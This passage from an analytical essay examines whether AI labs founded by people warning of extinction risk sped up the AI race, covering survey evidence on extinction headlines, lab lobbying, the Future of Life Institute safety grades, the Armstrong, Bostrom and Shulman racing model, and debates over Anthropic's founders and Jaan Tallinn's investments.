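| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February 2024, 3,000 Americans) | +0.12 |
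| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (same people) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and it disappeared in the larger repeat. The only clearly significant result in the table, the rise of 0.18, is in the opposite direction. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

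This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But it does little to test Gebru's and Lennard's larger complaint about what companies, newspapers and governments spend their time on over several years. A senator with one afternoon for AI may have to choose between subjects, even if survey respondents can worry about both.

Warnings about extinction may also fail to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. Concern rose more after messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

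### Do warnings buy favourable laws?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, called the warnings science fiction and a wave of publicity meant to shape regulation. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accused AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Mistral, one of those rivals, raised a similar concern in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), telling Axios that it was risky to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everybody else.

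Before OpenAI existed, Altman was already thinking about how to present regulation. In his June 2015 plan, he told Musk that he would hold back a letter calling for regulation until the lab had started, and could then release it with a message like "now that we are doing this". He expected more people to support the letter after its release. This was a publicity tactic, but OpenAI had no product to protect yet, and in his first email about the lab Altman had promised to "aggressively support all regulation".

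OpenAI did not keep that promise. It lobbied against California's SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for frontier labs and which the governor vetoed, and it lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. During the debate over SB 53, a California transparency bill, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit's advocate, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was influencing such groups. More recently it backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists all of these actions.

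OpenAI fought strict rules when legislators proposed them, which counts against the theory that it warned about extinction to get such rules. Its opposition fits a simpler kind of self-interest, in which a company prefers weak rules and would like to help write them. The Illinois bill looks most like what Ng describes, but there OpenAI stood to gain protection from lawsuits, which does not depend on shutting out competitors.

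OpenAI's position may have changed in 2026. In September Altman welcomed a federal framework for AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). In November he and Brockman proposed a firm limit on how capable AI may become. Such a limit would restrict the leading labs first and give the others time to catch up, so it would be an odd way to protect OpenAI's lead. But they also want labs to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, which a rich lab can do more easily. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the same measure the week before.

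By December 2026 Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. The strictest on licensing is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). No licensing law exists so far, so the labs' warnings have not brought them one. If the big labs back licensing and it mostly keeps newcomers out, Ng's account will look much stronger.

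### What outsiders think of the labs

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known outside measure of how seriously labs take safety. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4.0. The table leaves out Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese firms that each got a D−.

| Lab | Has a founder warned of catastrophe? | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety |
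|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D | F |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

The four labs with a worried founder scored 1.90 on average, and the other three scored 0.71. But xAI, one of the four, scored half as much as Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called fears of AI far-fetched. So a founder's warnings are an unreliable guide to how his lab behaves. Even the highest-scoring labs did badly on existential safety, the subject of the warnings.

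The index measures the labs' reputation among people who already worry about AI. Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round. These ties don't prove bias, and the panel did not grade Anthropic generously. The three labs that failed did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders had less information about them. Mistral objects that the method penalises open models.

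The public has become more fearful of AI. Platformer cited a survey from early 2026 in which most American voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. The survey also found that AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue. Capital Brief argued that the labs' leaders had repeatedly told people AI could replace them "or worse", and now seemed baffled that people believed them. The warnings can't be the only cause, because many people also worry about their jobs. In a 2025 Pew survey, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

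These surveys asked about AI, not the companies building it, and people can fear a technology while trusting a particular company to handle it. The closest evidence on trust is a 2026 survey in Europe, which found that most people did not trust American or Chinese technology companies with their data. That distrust is a poor starting point for labs that ask the public to trust them with AI, which they call far more dangerous.

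## Did labs founded to reduce the danger speed up the race?

OpenAI almost certainly sped up the race, because the success of ChatGPT made language models Google's most urgent business problem. Anthropic's effect is harder to judge. Its founders built GPT-3 while they were at OpenAI and showed other labs that larger models work better, but they also kept their first chatbot private in 2022, when they might have released it before ChatGPT. A lab can speed up the race and still make a catastrophe less likely, if its extra care reduces the risk by more than the lost time increases it.

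### The argument for building it yourself

Founders who feared AI gave roughly the same argument for building it:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. How well it goes depends on who builds it.
3. We would be more careful than the people now in the lead.
4. Our joining won't speed up the others, or make them less careful, by enough to cancel the benefit.

The founders seldom stated the premise about speed, and Altman's May 2015 email to Musk does not mention it. The premise doesn't follow from AGI being inevitable, because an inevitable technology can still arrive ten years earlier or later, and ten more years of safety research could matter a great deal.

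A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the new lab. The new lab has a one-in-four chance of reaching AGI first, and if it does, the risk is 10%. If nobody else changes their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 17.5%. But if the extra competition raises the risk at the other labs from 20% to more than about 23.3%, the new lab increases the overall risk, even if its founders are right that they are twice as careful as everybody else.

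Anyone who distrusts the current leader can use this argument, so each lab gave somebody a reason to start the next one. OpenAI's founders applied it to Google, Anthropic's founders to OpenAI, and Musk used it again when he launched xAI. Musk and Amodei both once treated OpenAI as the careful lab and later decided it wasn't. That is good evidence that even worried insiders struggle to predict which labs will be careful.

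Tallinn, who has known Hassabis since about 2011, says that Hassabis once planned to build up a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that this plan stopped working after OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between labs so easily that none gets far ahead. The plan might have failed anyway, since Google owned DeepMind and could have refused to stop.

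### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition might make labs less careful. Their model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *μ* is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is small, a weak team can win by cutting corners.
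- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds somebody else succeeding. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

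In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium, each lab then chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With three labs (*n* = 3), *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, *s* is about 0.67, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster.

The labs stop there because none of them would gain by changing its safety level alone. If one lab cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. It values winning about 0.33 more than letting a rival win, so it gains about 0.0033. But it would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. That lowers its expected payoff by about 0.0033, which cancels the gain.

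The table shows the chance of disaster for different numbers of labs, with *μ* = 1.

| Number of labs | Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

When more labs compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If enmity between the labs is moderate, adding a third lab to the race raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%.

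If every lab can see how capable the others are, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second lab divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, while a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. This is close to Hassabis's plan, which new labs could spoil by shrinking the lead. If *μ* = 1, the average lead is a third with two labs but a sixth with five.

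More labs can also reduce the risk. If each lab knows only its own capability, only the weaker ones skimp on safety, and a weak lab rarely wins against many others. When capability matters a lot (*μ* = 4) and *e* = 0.5, going from two labs to three lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Armstrong and colleagues still thought encouraging teams to merge would usually help more than splitting them up.

### What the model leaves out

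All the teams in the model have the same enmity and choose their safety levels in the same way, so it cannot test whether founders who feared AI were unusually careful, as they believed. But it does point to a problem with their argument. Founders said they started labs because it matters who builds AI, and enmity measures how strongly a team believes this. In the model, a team that didn't mind who succeeded would choose complete safety. Musk's emails about DeepMind show that he minded a great deal.

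The model also leaves out safety methods that spread from one lab to another. If a lab invents a cheap way to make AI safer and its rivals adopt it, an extra lab could lower the risk for everybody. In the forum thread *AI arms race*, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model, and pointed out that developers need some safety just to make a product that works. The model gives the chance that the winner causes a disaster, but not how soon somebody wins.

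### The charge against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 a critic in the AI safety community argued in a forum post that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". He accepted that they worried about safety, but thought their decisions had sped up AI so much that nothing they did later could make up for it.

Most of the critic's evidence comes from the Anthropic founders' time at OpenAI. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who all later co-founded Anthropic, published their paper on scaling laws. Every other lab could learn from it that larger models would be predictably better. By the critic's account, which relies on Karen Hao's reporting, no other company was then prepared to train language models on so much text. Even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean could not persuade Google's executives to invest much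 more in language models. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

He gives no calculation for that figure. But the direction seems right, because Google had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 without releasing it, and treated chatbots as urgent only after ChatGPT came out.

Competition for researchers is weaker evidence of acceleration. When OpenAI hired Sutskever from Google, it did not add a researcher to the field. But it let him and his colleagues concentrate on larger models, and its mission may have attracted people who would not have worked on AGI for an ordinary company. On Manifold, Tallinn suggested that lab leaders who admit the danger have more legitimacy with their staff. He thought the billions Mark Zuckerberg had to spend on hiring were some evidence that dismissing the danger is expensive. If he is right,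 founders who worried about the danger could more easily hire the people who make AI progress fast.

Anthropic's own releases are better evidence of how its founders acted once they were in charge. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, then announced Claude 3 in March 2024 as better than GPT-4. A commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* replied that being slightly ahead on a few chosen measures, a year after GPT-4, was "hardly a major accelerant". Another thought the perception of being ahead mattered more.

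The first commenter's case was reasonable in 2024, but it is much harder to make now that Anthropic sells some of the most capable models available and uses AI to develop their successors. One forum member recalled that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had sincerely believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees told the same forum member that this had been a general aim, never a commitment. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) argued that the company's trillion-dollar listing and the breakneck pace of the technology were bringing an AI apocalypse closer.

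### Replies from inside the labs

An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong, and said they "would have quit and spoken out years ago otherwise". They did not have time for a detailed rebuttal, but said they had written down conditions under which they would leave, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and another forum member later asked why that didn't meet the employee's conditions.

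The employee's reply is good evidence that some staff have thought seriously about when to leave, but it doesn't show that they are right about the company's effect on the race. Insiders disagree about that effect. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns* (Bashir, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left in September 2026, accusing the labs of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion defended working at the labs without denying that it speeds them up. He argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, people who worry less will fill the jobs. He thought this mattered more than the small delay that refusing would cause. Whether he is right depends on how much influence worried employees have. OpenAI's staff had a lot of influence in November 2023, but they used it to bring Altman back.

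One defence of the early scaling work itself is that it prevented a "hardware overhang". If labs hold back while chips get cheaper, somebody can later train a much larger model all at once, and society has less time to adapt. Building larger models early makes progress more gradual. The argument could be true, but any lab could use it as an excuse to hurry. The critic also pointed out that Altman, who had used a version of the argument, later sought enormous investments in new chip factories, which would add to the supply of chips that was supposed to be the problem.

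### Would it have happened anyway?

Google and Facebook were investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. In 2017, when Google had far more GPUs than OpenAI, its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT. Somebody would very probably have built large language models even without the founders who worried about existential risk.

Google had the researchers, the chips and the basic design, but it moved slowly until a competitor alarmed its leaders. This is much better evidence for the claim that AGI is coming anyway than for the claim that the new labs added little speed.

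Whether AI can be stopped is also partly a political question. Tallinn notes that companies could probably have made money from human cloning but people decided not to do it, and that governments worked hard to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Large AI training runs need a lot of expensive chips, so governments could restrict them too. In his 2023 interview with Semafor, Tallinn said he wanted governments to cap the computing power that labs may use to train a model. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts that some government action will be necessary, but wants rules to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". Labs that argue for light rules while assuming that nobody can stop AI help to make it harder to stop.

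### Did safety practices spread?

Anthropic's founders hoped that rivals would copy its precautions, an idea Amodei calls a "race to the top" (Dubach 2026, *Two Anthropics*). There is some evidence that this happened, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. But the British government had also asked leading labs to set out such policies before its AI Safety Summit that November, and Dubach notes that shared pressure from regulators could explain the similarity.

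Competitors also influenced Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause because of them. Those competitors have weakened similar promises. If Anthropic gets credit for the rules its rivals copied, it probably also deserves some blame for making those rules easier to abandon.

Technical methods have spread further. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and the lab trains the system to produce the kind they prefer. Labs across the industry now use it to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers. It also made language models pleasant enough for ordinary people to use, which helped make ChatGPT a success. In an earlier interview on Manifold, Tallinn said that almost every advance in safety soon helps make AI more capable. Publishing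 a good safety method can therefore also speed up the race.

### Tallinn's reasons and doubts

Few people have discussed this problem as openly as Tallinn, who funded both DeepMind and Anthropic. He invested to "displace money that doesn't care", he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), and to have a voice inside the labs. He told Manifold that his main constraint was to avoid accelerating them, so he was "always like a small investor". That description fits DeepMind, where he ended up with about 1%, much better than Anthropic, whose first funding round he led.

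Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start, calling its creation both a good thing and "proliferation". By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the letter asking for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be working with such dangerous technology.

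In the 2025 discussion he defended his investments by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had refused. He also argued that he can give more to AI safety if his investments do well, and that the world needs his donations most if AI moves fast. But he admitted that investing had signalled approval, which had made him hesitate at the time. He did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined.

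The first of these reasons weakens Tallinn's earlier case for investing. If other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, his money did little to speed it up, but he still needed some influence over the company to make it safer. He turned down a board seat because he feared a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, to join the board, and Muehlhauser served for a time. In 2026 Tallinn said he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. He also thought that pointing to "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic make its first hires and so grow faster.

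His donations are the strongest part of his defence. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire. In April 2026 he estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year to build AI and less than $1 billion to make it safe, so a few billion dollars from one donor could more than double spending on safety. But he could not easily sell his shares while Anthropic was private, and he had accepted that his policy works badly if AGI arrives very soon.

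Wei Dai, another member of the forum, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, help with something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in its favour. He said he had no regrets, even after another user suggested that the money would have grown about 350-fold. He doubted that he could find enough recipients for the money who would not end up doing more harm than good.

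In December 2026 Tallinn called for a halt to AI training, though he said people could keep using current models. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. A halt could make his Anthropic shares worth much less, so his call for one is stronger evidence of his beliefs than his investments were.

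### What evidence would help?

Nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI. Its rivals' behaviour since 2022 is also a poor guide to what they would have done without it, because they were reacting to it. Some evidence could still narrow the disagreement:

- **Google's plans before ChatGPT.** If internal documents show that executives meant to release a chatbot in 2023 anyway, OpenAI probably brought the race forward by months. If they had shelved the idea, several years becomes more plausible.
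- **How rivals respond to delays.** OpenAI's eleven-day pause and Anthropic's six-week delay are too short to tell us much. If a lab stopped for six months and others slowed down too, that would suggest that its competition had been driving them. If they carried on at the same speed, one lab's departure probably would not buy much time.
- **How quickly rivals catch up.** If other labs match each advance within weeks, a missing lab might seem to make little difference. But they may be copying the leader, so researchers would need to find out whether they had started the work before the leader published its results.
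- **Which precautions spread without a law.** Rivals who copied an expensive safeguard when no government was asking for it would be good evidence for a race to the top.

An agreement between the labs to slow down would help the founders' case most. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, he published data on how well the company's successive models predict text. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December but argued against a cap based on that measure alone. He said that the measure misses the gains from later training, that labs could deliberately make their scores look worse, and that a cap would push them towards a kind of training that may be riskier.

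Sharing such figures could be dangerous if no agreement follows. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two labs with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5 run no risk of disaster when nobody knows how capable either lab is, but a 42% risk when everybody knows. But the labs would need some of this information to agree on a limit and check compliance. Worried founders will have a much better argument for having joined the race if the labs reach an agreement and keep to it even when one of them could gain by breaking it.
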